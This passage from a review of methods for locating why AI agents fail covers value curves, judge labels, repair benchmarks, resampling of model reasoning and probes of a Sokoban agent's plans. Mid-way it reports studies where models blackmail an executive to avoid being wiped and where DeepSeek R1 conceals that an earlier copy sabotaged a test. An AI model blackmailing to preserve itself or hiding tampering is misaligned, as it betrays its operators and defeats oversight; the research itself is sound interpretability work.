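| After the point of no return | 43 |
| No mistake named | 26 |

The measured chance of success did not fall at 107 of the 162 labelled steps (66%). Some of these results were almost inevitable, because 43 of the labels came after the point of no return, when the agent had very little left to lose. But at least 64 of the other 119 labels showed no drop either. Sixteen continuations on each side of a step are too few to detect a small loss reliably. Large losses would have been easier to detect, but a drop of 0.2 or more appeared at only nine labels.

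The two GPT-6 models came closest. Each placed its label within three steps of the decisive step in about 32% of the runs, while o3 did so in 4%. A window of that size covers about 9% of a typical run. A serious weakness of the GPT-6 models was that each found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs when it wasn't told the outcome. GPT-5.5 found one in four of those runs, and o3 in three.

Shen and colleagues found that agreement between judges depended heavily on which two they compared. Across the 57 failed and successful runs, the two GPT-6 models gave the same answer 52 times, GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed 21 times, and GPT-6.1 Sol and o3 agreed only nine times. Counting the two GPT-6 models as independent opinions would make a consensus look much stronger than it is.

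### Human readers

A human annotator with a software background labelled 30 of the failed runs and the ten successful ones without seeing the outcomes. The annotator marked a mistake in only one successful run, far fewer than the GPT-6 judges did. In the failed runs, the annotator marked 23 mistakes. Two were inside the decisive interval, three before it, eight after it and ten beyond the point of no return. Replay measured ten of the labelled steps directly, and at five of them the chance of success did not fall.

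The study had one annotator, so it doesn't measure how much people would disagree. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), physicists looked for the first wrong step in model-written reasoning. Pairs of them agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43% on the exact step and 64% to within one step. Rahman and colleagues found higher agreement on agent runs, with two annotators per run reaching a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 for the first mistake (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). So people can learn to apply a definition of "first mistake" fairly consistently, but the steps they label may not have reduced the agent's chance of success.

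### Cliffs and erosion

Some failures have no single step to find. Shen and colleagues measure how concentrated the loss is:

C = largest drop / sum of all drops,

using the fitted curve. They call a failure a cliff if C is at least 0.5 and erosion otherwise. The five-step run from the first section is a cliff, because the wrong diagnosis accounts for 0.45 of the total loss of 0.60, which gives C = 0.75. Of the 47 real failures, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion.

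One of the clearest drops in success occurred while an agent was working on a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. At step 5 the agent read the code for the class that contained the bug, and 9 of 32 continuations from there succeeded. At step 6 it ran a harmless file search, but on the assumption that the bug must be in a different class, and none of the 32 continuations from there succeeded. Three of the judges marked step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong diagnosis in full, and o3 marked a passing test run at step 49.

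In a failure with the mathematics library SymPy, the chance of success instead fell gradually over about twenty steps while the agent pursued a mistaken idea. The largest single drop accounted for only a fifth of the loss. The GPT-6 judges marked step 7, where the agent formed the idea. The other two judges marked step 34, where the agent applied its fix, six steps after the point of no return. Step 7 is a reasonable choice for where the reasoning went wrong, but most of the loss happened later.

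The decisive step usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit. Only 6% of decisive steps were edits, compared with 31% of the judges' labels. Judges seem to notice a wrong idea when the agent writes it into the code, often after the agent has been following it for a while.

### A second, weaker agent

Shen and colleagues repeated the study with a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model.

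| | 27-billion-parameter agent | 9-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate over all tasks | 68% | 34% |
| Failed runs measured | 47 | 60 |
| Judges' answers on the decisive step | 7 of 188 | 14 of 240 |
| Labelled steps with no drop | 66% | 63% |
| Cliffs | 17 | 20 |
| Erosion | 30 | 40 |
| Successful runs in which each GPT-6 judge found a mistake | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Continuations that used up the budget | 31% | 58% |

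The results for the labels are very similar. The last row affects how to read the curves, because part of a late drop can come from the agent running out of steps rather than from a bad decision it had just made. When the researchers restored the full step budget at each restart, the decisive step moved later in four of the ten runs they tested with the larger agent and in all ten with the smaller one. Both agents come from the same model family and used the same simple coding framework, so other agents may lose their chances of success at different points.

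### Real mistakes that cost nothing

A mistake label can be correct even when value doesn't drop at that step, because the agent may later correct the mistake. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents still solved the task in 72% of the software engineering runs that contained a first mistake, because failing tests and error messages often exposed the problem. On general computer tasks, where feedback was poorer, they recovered in only 19%. The software result is hard to reconcile with Rahman and colleagues' description of the first mistake as the event that decides a run. They also found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs.

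A mistake can also leave the value unchanged because the agent nearly always makes it (see the first section). Such a habit may be the most important thing to fix in the agent, but it wouldn't show up in a value curve.

The same disagreement occurs in research on training models to check mathematical reasoning. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared a judge's reading with estimates from continuations on 860,000 samples, and the two methods agreed on the location of the error in only about 40% of them. The paper attributes this mainly to the continuations, since a model can reach a correct answer through incorrect reasoning. That objection is fair if the aim is to find false statements, but weaker if the aim is to find where a particular agent lost its chance of success.

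### Restarting the agent

Shen and colleagues also asked whether the labels would help a program that decides when to abandon a run and start again. The value of a fresh start is the agent's chance of solving the task within the remaining steps. The restart point is the first step where that value exceeds the value of continuing by at least 0.10. The table gives estimates for the larger agent, calculated from the measured curves.

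| When to restart | Success on failed runs | Success on all runs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.44 | |
| At the restart point | 0.29 | 0.57 | +0.13 |
| At the decisive step | 0.26 | 0.56 | +0.12 |
| At the point of no return | 0.20 | 0.53 | +0.09 |
| At GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 0.32 | 0.40 | −0.04 |
| At GPT-6 Astra's label | 0.32 | 0.37 | −0.07 |
| At GPT-5.5's label | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.08 |
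| At o3's label | 0.12 | 0.41 | −0.03 |
| Always at step 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 | −0.07 |

Using the judges' labels to decide restarts lowers the overall success rate, but the comparison is uneven. The researchers had curves only for failed runs, so they assumed that the first three restart rules would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed. They did not assume this for the judges' labels. On failed runs alone, the GPT-6 labels did slightly better than the restart point, and restarting every run at step 10 did best. The judges' labels therefore lower the overall rate largely because they interrupt runs that would have succeeded.

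The researchers then actually restarted the agent, eight times for each of the 30 runs that had a restart point. It succeeded in 39% of the 240 attempts, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. In 13 of the 30 runs, however, the restart point was step 0, where restarting is the same as continuing and any estimated advantage is noise. When the published results are split, they show no gain for those 13 runs (26% compared with 27%) and a large gain for the other 17 (49% compared with 25%). The researchers did not test restarts at the steps the judges labelled.

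For the smaller agent, the estimated gain at the restart point was only 0.05, and using any judge's label again lowered success. Shen and colleagues do not rely on this agent's restart results because so many of its continuations ran out of steps.

First-mistake labels can still help in choosing among finished runs. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a four-billion-parameter model, to reproduce these labels. Using Scout to pick the best of several runs raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of terminal tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench. Picking a run this way requires recognizing bad runs, which is easier than locating the step that made a run fail.

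### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it repairs the run

Canale and Soulis avoid labels altogether. In their benchmark, ReplayRCA, a model reads a failed run, chooses one step and proposes one replacement action. The original agent then continues by itself. The score, called causal repair, is

ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ),

where a′ is the replacement, aₜ is the agent's original action at step t, Yⱼ is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 otherwise, and k = 5. The second term, the placebo, removes lucky recoveries such as the 27.7% success rate of random-step replay mentioned in the previous section. With the placebo subtracted, that do-nothing strategy scores −0.6 points.

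The failures come from a simulated online shop, where agents handle refunds, recalls and stock. Canale and Soulis kept 62 runs in which the agent failed repeatedly and rarely recovered when restarted. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 points, with a 95% interval of 40 to 63. The lowest score was +32.3, and no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

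In one failed run, a customer was owed compensation for late deliveries. The agent issued a series of refunds, sent an email at step 43 and finished at step 44. The automatic check found a missing or incomplete email.

| Step | Replacement | Models | Success with replacement | Success with original | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a different email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
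| 43 | Send a different email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up an order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

A benchmark with a single label would count either step 34 or step 43 as an incorrect answer, although changing either one helped. The last row shows a diagnosis that looked plausible but made things worse.

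A step's position alone is a poor guide to where success was lost. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step of every run, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. But on the customer-service failures that Naagarajan and Streif studied, always naming the last step beat every judge.

Agreement with other models is also an imperfect guide. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, in 87% of the runs, but ranked eighth at repairing them. With only 13 models, the rank correlation of 0.43 between agreement and causal repair is too uncertain to establish a relationship. Agreement was still somewhat informative within runs, where repairs at the most popular step scored +48.1 on average, compared with +30.5 at other steps.

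In a separate live test, GPT-6.1 Sol repaired less when it had to intervene during the run (+30.6) than when it diagnosed the same failures afterwards (+45.2).

A step that can be repaired may not be the step where the failure began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the amount would fix the outcome. Their benchmark accepts both repairs. That suits an operator who wants the task done, but it doesn't explain why the agent skipped the policy. The results also come from one simulated business, and a single model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures.

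### Does a repair for one agent work for another?

A repair helps only if the agent can make use of it afterwards. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) tested whether reruns by one model can be used to choose repairs for another. They took failed runs by a seven-billion-parameter Qwen agent and a fixed set of replacement actions. They had either the same agent or a different model continue five times from each replacement, and chose the replacement with the largest gain. They then measured how much each chosen replacement helped the original agent.

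In the household tasks of ALFWorld, letting a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model choose reduced the smaller agent's success probability by 0.25, a loss of about 36% of the benefit of choosing well. With a Llama model of similar size to the agent, the reduction was only 0.07. Adding reruns did little to make up the loss, since twenty per repair by the larger model were worth about as much as one by the agent itself.

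Part of the reason is that a stronger model may not need the repair. In one run, going to the fridge at the first step was the best repair for the smaller model. The larger model already succeeded from that step without help, so the repair had no value for it. But different repairs could also work better for each model. Liao and Liang collected new reruns for 37 failures where this had happened. On average, each model still did better with the repair that had worked better for it before than with the other model's, by 0.33 for the smaller model and 0.18 for the larger one.

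Training creates the same problem within one model. After a round of fine-tuning on successful repairs, later versions of the agent chose repairs that reduced the original version's success by 0.55 to 0.60. The later versions no longer needed help at most of the positions where the original did, so rerunning them gave little indication of which repairs were good for the original.

The best place to intervene depended especially on the agent. In a set of ALFWorld failures with three possible positions each, the best position was the same in the larger model's reruns as in the agent's own in 32% of cases, about what random choice would give. Two separate halves of the agent's own reruns agreed in 62% of cases.

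Once the position was fixed, the choice of action transferred between models much better. Where the original agent had a clearly useful repair in ALFWorld, other models usually picked the same action, and their choices helped it about as much as its own did (0.68 and 0.73, compared with 0.72). ALFWorld tasks often have one action that is good for every agent. Tasks in the online shop WebShop usually don't, and there another model's choices had a value of 0.10 in reward for the Qwen agent, compared with 0.17 for its own.

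## Do the reasons an agent writes down drive what it does?

A repair can show that another action would have saved a run, but not why the agent chose the action it did. Many language-model agents write out plans, doubts and justifications before they act. These often seem to explain the choice, but the agent might have acted the same way without them. Researchers test this by removing or changing parts of the written reasoning and measuring how often the answer or action changes.

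### Resampling from a single sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied the idea of resampling a step to single sentences of a model's reasoning. To measure the importance of a sentence S, they proceed as follows:

1. They cut the reasoning just before S and have the model write the rest 100 times. Each continuation begins with a replacement sentence T and ends with an answer, A′.
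2. They leave S in place and have the model write what follows another 100 times, which gives the answers A.
3. They discard the continuations from step 1 in which T means nearly the same as S.
4. They compare the two distributions of answers.

For step 3, a separate model turns each sentence into a vector. Two sentences count as different if their vectors are less similar than the median pair in the dataset. The score is

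importance(S) = D[p(A′ | T differs from S) ‖ p(A)],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Suppose the coding agent from the first section writes its wrong diagnosis as "The fault must be in the helper function". As before, it succeeds 15% of the time after this diagnosis and 90% of the time after the right one, which it reaches in 60 of 100 continuations.

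| Continuations compared with the original | Success rate | Importance of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60% | 0.6 ln(0.60/0.15) + 0.4 ln(0.40/0.85) = 0.53 |
| Only the 60 with a different meaning | 90% | 0.9 ln(0.90/0.15) + 0.1 ln(0.10/0.85) = 1.40 |

The filter keeps a sentence from scoring close to zero just because the model nearly always repeats it, as long as the model sometimes writes something else. The score doesn't show whether a sentence helped or hurt, so one that raised the success rate from 10% to 85% would also score 1.40.

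Bogdan and colleagues analyzed 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, such as those beginning with "Wait", had more influence on the answer than recalled facts or calculations. Calculations rank highest on an older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. But an earlier plan may already have determined which calculation the model would do.

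In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first leaned towards 20, because each of the five digits converts to four binary digits. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal first, which eventually led it to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. The forced-answer test did not show this rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

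### What attention adds

Bogdan and colleagues also used the model's attention to look for important sentences. For each attention head, they averaged the attention that a sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate attention on a few sentences. Plans, doubts and self-checks received the most attention from these heads.

Sentences that received more of this attention also tended to have more influence on later sentences when resampled, but the average correlation was only 0.22. A sentence's position also affects how much attention it receives. The researchers also tested influence more directly by blocking all attention to one sentence and measuring how the probabilities of later words changed. The results had an average correlation of 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences close together. Blocking attention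 creates a situation that never occurs in the model's normal use. Attention may help to choose which sentences to resample, but it is a weak substitute for resampling.

### When a deleted idea comes back

A model can drop a sentence and write the same idea a few lines later. If the coding agent replaces its wrong diagnosis with "Let me look at the helper function again", it may soon blame that function anyway. This continuation still counts as one without the diagnosis, so the importance score understates the diagnosis's influence.

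Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore keep removing the idea. After each resample, they find the sentence in the continuation that most resembles the original. If it is similar enough, they resample again from there. The number of rounds that the idea survives is its resilience. Their stricter score, which they call counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations in which the idea never returns:

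importance++(S) = D[p(A′ | no sentence from S onward resembles S) ‖ p(A)].

This can introduce a new bias. The wrong diagnosis may not reappear because the agent happened to find the real bug early, and the score would then count the effect of that discovery as an effect of the sentence's absence.

### Self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario that Anthropic researchers devised in 2025. An AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive will wipe it that afternoon and that the same executive is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair, and their reasoning often includes statements such as "My primary goal is survival," which a reader would naturally take as the motive.

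The researchers collected 20 blackmail runs from each of four reasoning models and resampled 100 times at every sentence. In all four models, statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, with a resilience of about one to four rounds. Their score on the stricter importance measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two options, a divergence of 0.003 is equivalent to a change from a 50% to a 54% chance. Sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing the executive about the affair, had more influence. The original importance score had shown little difference between the categories, so this result depends on using the stricter score.

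Inserting extra self-preservation statements also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate, so the stated reason seems to have had little influence. But the emails about the wipe stayed in the prompt and could still have influenced the model without any sentence about survival. Macar and colleagues therefore describe this as a null finding that does not settle whether self-preservation plays a role. Testing the threat itself would require removing it from the emails.

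### Why edits by hand can mislead

Many earlier studies tested the influence of reasoning by inserting sentences that researchers had written. Macar and colleagues compared such sentences with ones the model produced when resampled at the same point. Both kinds expressed doubts, ethical concerns or other thoughts that might deter blackmail. The hand-written sentences had small, inconsistent effects on the blackmail rate, as did sentences from other models or from the same model's other runs. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

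The model ignored 24% to 28% of the foreign sentences and 11% of its own. But the foreign sentences changed its immediate plan almost as often as its own did (62% to 65% of the time, compared with 67%), so much of the difference in outcomes probably arose later, when the model returned to its earlier course.

Text that an agent didn't write can strongly affect what it does when the text names an action and the agent has to act at once. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that had to fetch a key and pass a locked door in a small grid. They added a sentence saying that the agent's second-choice move was correct, then forced it to move. The agent switched to that move every time when it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral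 sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

### Reasoning in agents that use tools

Experiments with tools confirm that reasoning can determine an action. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave agents a set of files to archive and forbade them to touch locked ones. Background events changed some locks, and the agents were not told the new state, so they had to work it out from the history. When an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model reasoned before acting, the share of its attempts that hit a locked file fell from 49% to 6%. Meaningless filler of the same length did not help.

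They then swapped the model's reasoning between pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. When the file was locked, the model never moved it after the reasoning written for that history, but moved it in 43 of 114 pairs after the reasoning written for the unlocked version. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history changed the decision in at most two pairs.

When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the sentences about the lock, the decision changed in just one pair, so the model seems to have followed the plan or conclusion of the whole passage rather than the stated fact alone. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) similarly finds that agents carry out the decisions they state but often fail to draw the right conclusion from their own reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi's swap had little effect on a second, nine-billion-parameter model when the lock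 had changed during the run.

Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, extended sentence resampling to an agent that reads files. DeepSeek R1 took a mathematics test and found a note from an earlier copy of itself. The earlier copy wrote that it had made the test too easy in order to stop models from being deployed in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. It often reasoned that it should be consistent with the earlier copy because they were the same model.

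Resampling such sentences whenever they appeared reduced concealment to 33.0%, so this stated reason had an effect. Changing the note's source to a whistleblowing employee had about three times the effect, reducing concealment to 7.4%. The source may also have influenced R1 without appearing in its reasoning, or the filter may have missed some references to it.

In another test, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email to investors and discovered that the company's technology helped a government monitor an ethnic minority. The model disclosed this in 65% of runs. Aditya and Gerson asked it to justify its edits, then changed the documents to weaken one possible motive at a time.

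| Motive | Justifications that cited it | Disclosure rate after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting investors | 100% | 54% |
| Legal compliance | 97% | 56% |
| Ethical concerns | 84% | 35% |

The least cited of these motives had the largest effect. The model's justifications included too many motives to show which mattered most, but when it had to rank them, it most often put human rights first, in line with the experiment. Resampling its reasoning did not produce promising results in this case.

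### Influences that the reasoning never mentions

The text can also omit an influential factor. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They chose 40 questions on which a wrong hint changed the model's answers. For each question, they selected one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue.

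The model gave the hinted answer more often as more sentences were moved. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. The hint had influenced many small choices, including whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. A search for one decisive sentence would therefore mostly miss the hint's influence.

The same pattern appeared when a model decided whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in the name. In a statistical analysis, the topics the model raised accounted for 77.5% of the difference in its decisions between names typical of Black women and those typical of White men. A reader would see comments about an applicant being overqualified, for example, but couldn't tell that the name had made such comments more or less likely.

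Some of the reasoning may also come too late to affect what the agent does. In the grid experiment, the move that the agent would make if interrupted typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. In all but one of the 753 decisions where the text stated a choice, the move had settled before that statement, with a median lead of 523 tokens. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that a model's decision to call a tool is often detectable in its activations before it writes any reasoning. When the researchers altered the activations to reverse the decision, the reasoning that followed often justified the new choice.

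### Tracing an action back through its context

An agent's stated reason may not affect its action, and the agent can leave out something that did, so an auditor may prefer to trace the action to earlier material in the transcript. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed this in *The Why Behind the Action* for any action, whether or not the run failed. But one action can have several sources. If a customer-service agent cancels a booking, the permission may come from a company policy and the booking number from the customer.

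Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, therefore make the auditor's question part of the input. Their method returns the step where the relevant information first appeared and the later steps that carried it to the action. It doesn't need access to the agent's model. Instead, a small open model reads the history and compares the actual action with an alternative that lacks the element in question, such as proceeding without that booking number. Each earlier token then gets the weight

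weight = gradient × exp(similarity to the question / τ),

where the gradient measures how strongly a small change to the token would shift the model's preference between the two actions, and τ controls how much the question counts. A step's score is the sum of its tokens' weights divided by the square root of their number, which limits the advantage of long steps.

The researchers built a benchmark of 1,396 questions, with labels that GPT-5.6 drafted and people checked. On 1,041 held-out questions, a combination of three small models found the correct source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models the researchers prompted. Claude was slightly better at recovering the steps in between.

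The method's ranking of sources depends on the question it is given. In a test on 40 runs, the average of 1/rank for the correct source was 0.67 with the original question, 0.51 with a vague one and 0.36 with a question about a different aspect of the same action. A score of 1 would mean the correct source always ranked first. On Who&When, however, the method found the decisive step in only 23.8% of the algorithm-generated runs, about half the accuracy of the best recent judges.

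Liu and colleagues state that their method traces an action to its basis in the visible history, not to the causes inside the agent's model. Small models that predicted the agent's actions better were not consistently better at attributing them, and some did better than the agent's own model. This suggests that the method mainly detects which earlier text is relevant to an action. If the agent would have cancelled the booking without any policy, the method could still attribute the cancellation to the policy. Finding out whether the policy mattered would require removing it and running the agent again.

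## Do step attributions reveal an agent's strategy?

A developer who knows which steps decided one run may still not know how the agent will behave in the next. Predicting that requires knowing the agent's strategy, the stable pattern in its choices that would hold if circumstances changed. Some researchers believe that important steps reveal this strategy. Guo and colleagues say that EDGE, their method for ranking the steps of a game, provides "strategy-level" explanations, by which they mean identifying the time steps that contribute most to each game's final reward.

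### The case that important steps show a strategy

The best evidence for this view is that the same steps can be important in many games. Guo and colleagues collected 2,000 games that an agent had won and used EDGE to find the 30 time steps that were most often critical. They then made the agent act randomly at those steps in 500 new games. In Pong, its win rate fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points for steps chosen by other methods. In two games with simulated humanoid robots, the win rate fell by 35 and 43 points, but the best other method was within about two points of EDGE.

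The Pong rankings therefore held for games that EDGE had not analyzed. However, the rankings only list step numbers, so a developer can learn from them when the agent's choices matter, but not what the agent tends to choose or what it responds to.

*Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory* (Blakeman and Mareschal, 2022) argues that key steps are explanations in their own right. Someone explaining how to bake a cake can list the main steps without saying how to crack an egg or why the cake needs a raising agent, and another person can still follow the list. Blakeman and Mareschal built agents with a separate memory for states that the main network evaluated poorly. After training, they gave each agent a test run and listed the memories it relied on most, along with the actions it took. In simple grid worlds, the lists for the best agents contained the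 essential moves and left out most of the others. Untrained agents also learned faster when given such lists.

A list that helps another agent must contain useful information about the task, but it may reveal little about how the first agent makes its choices. In another of their experiments, a car has to roll backwards to gain enough speed to climb a hill. A trained agent produced different lists in two test runs with the same policy, partly because the car started in different places.

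Surveys disagree about how to classify such methods. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls EDGE a global explanation of the agent's policy, while Saulières places it among methods that explain a particular sequence of steps. Both descriptions have some basis because EDGE learns one set of weights from many games and assigns those weights to time steps.

### An agent that always takes the key

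Suppose an agent starts in a room with a key and three useless objects. It can take only one object, and the room locks behind it when it leaves. It then walks down a corridor to a locked door, which it can try to open any number of times. Nothing in this environment is random, and the agent always takes the key, so it always succeeds.

The agent's chance of success is 1 before and after every step, so the value curve is flat. Taking the key has an action value of 1 and an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0. The value curve is also flat in any run where neither the agent nor the world is random. Only one continuation is possible from each point, so V(hₜ) = Y throughout and every value drop is zero.

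Resampling the choice also gives zero credit, because the agent takes the key again every time. But if a researcher makes the agent take one of the four objects at random, its success rate falls from 100% to 25%. The credit for taking the key therefore depends on which alternative it is compared with.

| What the method compares the choice with | Calculation | Credit for taking the key |
|---|---|---|
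| The agent's average result (advantage) | 1 − 1 | 0 |
| Another draw from the same agent (resampling) | 1 − 1 | 0 |
| One of the four objects at random (criticality) | 1 − 0.25 | 0.75 |
| A random object other than the key (StateMask's random action) | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| The worst object (HIGHLIGHTS) | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| A starting value of zero (RUDDER) | 1 − 0 | 1 |

The StateMask row differs from the criticality row because StateMask requires the random action to differ from the agent's own. RUDDER gives taking the key full credit only because the agent does it first. If the agent always looked around the room before taking the key, RUDDER would give 1 to looking around and 0 to taking the key.

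The curve flattens gradually as the agent becomes more likely to take the key. Suppose the agent takes the key with probability p and always succeeds once it has the key, so its chance of success at the start is p. Taking the key has an advantage of 1 − p, while forcing a random choice lowers the chance of success by p − 0.25.

| Probability of taking the key | Advantage of taking it | Loss from a random choice |
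|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The two numbers always add up to 0.75, the difference between taking the key and taking a random object. As the agent takes the key more consistently, the advantage gives that choice less credit and the random-action test gives it more. The falling advantage suits training, because an agent that always takes the key has nothing left to learn about that choice. It is less suitable for describing the agent, because a choice the agent always makes has an advantage of zero.

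The random-action test does find that choice, but the size of the loss depends partly on how many useless objects are in the room. With 99 instead of three, the loss would be 0.99, even though the agent would be no more committed to the key. The test also doesn't show why the agent takes the key.

### Two strategies with the same trajectory

Two agents could take the key in this room for different reasons. One recognizes keys and takes them wherever they are. The other takes whatever is furthest to the left, which here happens to be the key. Both then walk down the corridor and open the door. Without the key, both would wait at the door until time ran out.

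Every credit in the first table is then the same for both agents. Replaying the run with different actions can't distinguish them either, because the agents respond identically to every situation those actions could lead to. If their transcripts contain only observations and actions, a judge would see identical text for both. Their written reasoning might differ, but the reasons an agent gives may have little influence on what it does.

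Moving the key to the right immediately distinguishes the two agents. The agent that recognizes keys still succeeds, while the other takes a useless object and fails. Collecting more runs helps only if the situation varies, since a thousand rooms with the key on the left would all produce the same run.

A similar problem affects the clips of real agents that HIGHLIGHTS selects. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may look alike in these clips if they act similarly in the selected states, even when their overall abilities differ greatly. The paper presents a way to compare agents by showing where their policies disagree.

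### What people learn from important moments

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested whether such clips help people understand an agent. They trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. Eating a power pill lets the player eat the ghosts for a short time. The agents had different rewards:

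- The regular agent received the normal game score.
- The power pill agent received a reward only for eating power pills.
- The fear-ghosts agent received the normal score and a large penalty when a ghost caught it.

The researchers assigned 133 participants to four groups. Two groups watched clips around states sampled at random from the agents' play, and two watched clips chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids showing similar states. In each pair, one group also saw pixel saliency maps.

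For each agent, participants chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They gained points for correct objects and lost points for wrong ones. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose the one from each pair they would want to play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better player.

| Clips shown | Average score for choosing objects | Correct comparisons |
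|---|---|---|
| Random states | 1.50 | 54% |
| Important states | 2.50 | 70% |
| Random states with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important states with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Showing people important states instead of random clips clearly helped them identify what an agent was pursuing. Without saliency maps, it also helped them choose the better player. People who saw only random clips did little better at this than the 50% expected from guessing. When both groups had saliency maps, the difference between them in choosing the better player was small and not statistically significant.

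Adding saliency maps produced no significant improvement in either task. Participants who saw them with important states wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies (average score 2.13 versus 1.50), but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088). They also mentioned more often that the agents focused on the area around Pac-Man. Most participants did not mention using the maps, and Huber and colleagues suggest that people found them hard to follow in a moving video.

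These results support using importance scores to choose which clips to watch. Participants saw what the agent did in several situations, so they did not have to infer its strategy from the scores themselves. The agents also had different goals that showed in their play. The study did not test whether people could distinguish two agents that behaved alike in the clips but differently elsewhere.

A follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), replaced the saliency maps with reward decomposition, which splits an agent's expected reward into parts, such as the reward it expects from each goal. The agent learns this breakdown during training, so it is part of the system that makes the decisions. In two user studies, both the HIGHLIGHTS clips and the reward decomposition had significant benefits.

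Guo and colleagues also tested EDGE with 30 participants. Eleven of the 15 who saw EDGE's important steps identified the well-trained agent from a few games, compared with 10 of the 15 who saw saliency maps. But 21 of the 30 found EDGE more helpful for understanding why an agent had won or lost. The highlighted steps seemed to help people explain a result, with no clear benefit for judging the agent as a whole.

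### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Researchers have found stronger evidence of strategy by examining an agent's internal workings. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. The network's designers had not given it a planning procedure or a model of the game, and the researchers wanted to know whether it had learned to plan anyway.

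They trained linear probes to read the agent's future moves from its activations. For each square on the board, one probe takes the 32 numbers the network stores for that square and predicts whether the agent will step onto it again, and from which direction. Another predicts whether the agent will push a box off the square, and which way. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes did much better than similar probes given only the board, so the network had already computed much of what the agent was going to do.

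Together, the predictions for all the squares give a map of the agent's plan. The plans usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent seemed to extend these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to drop those that turned out to be blocked. When the agent had to wait five steps before its first move, the predictions grew more accurate as it kept computing.

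To find out whether the agent used these plans, the researchers changed them. They designed levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then altered the activations for selected squares:

new activations = old activations + w,

where w is the direction that a probe had learned for a particular prediction. On the short route, they added the direction for "the agent will never step here". At the start of the long route, they added the one for stepping onto it. They did the same with the routes along which the agent pushes a box. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated it with random directions of similar size.

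| Network layer | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
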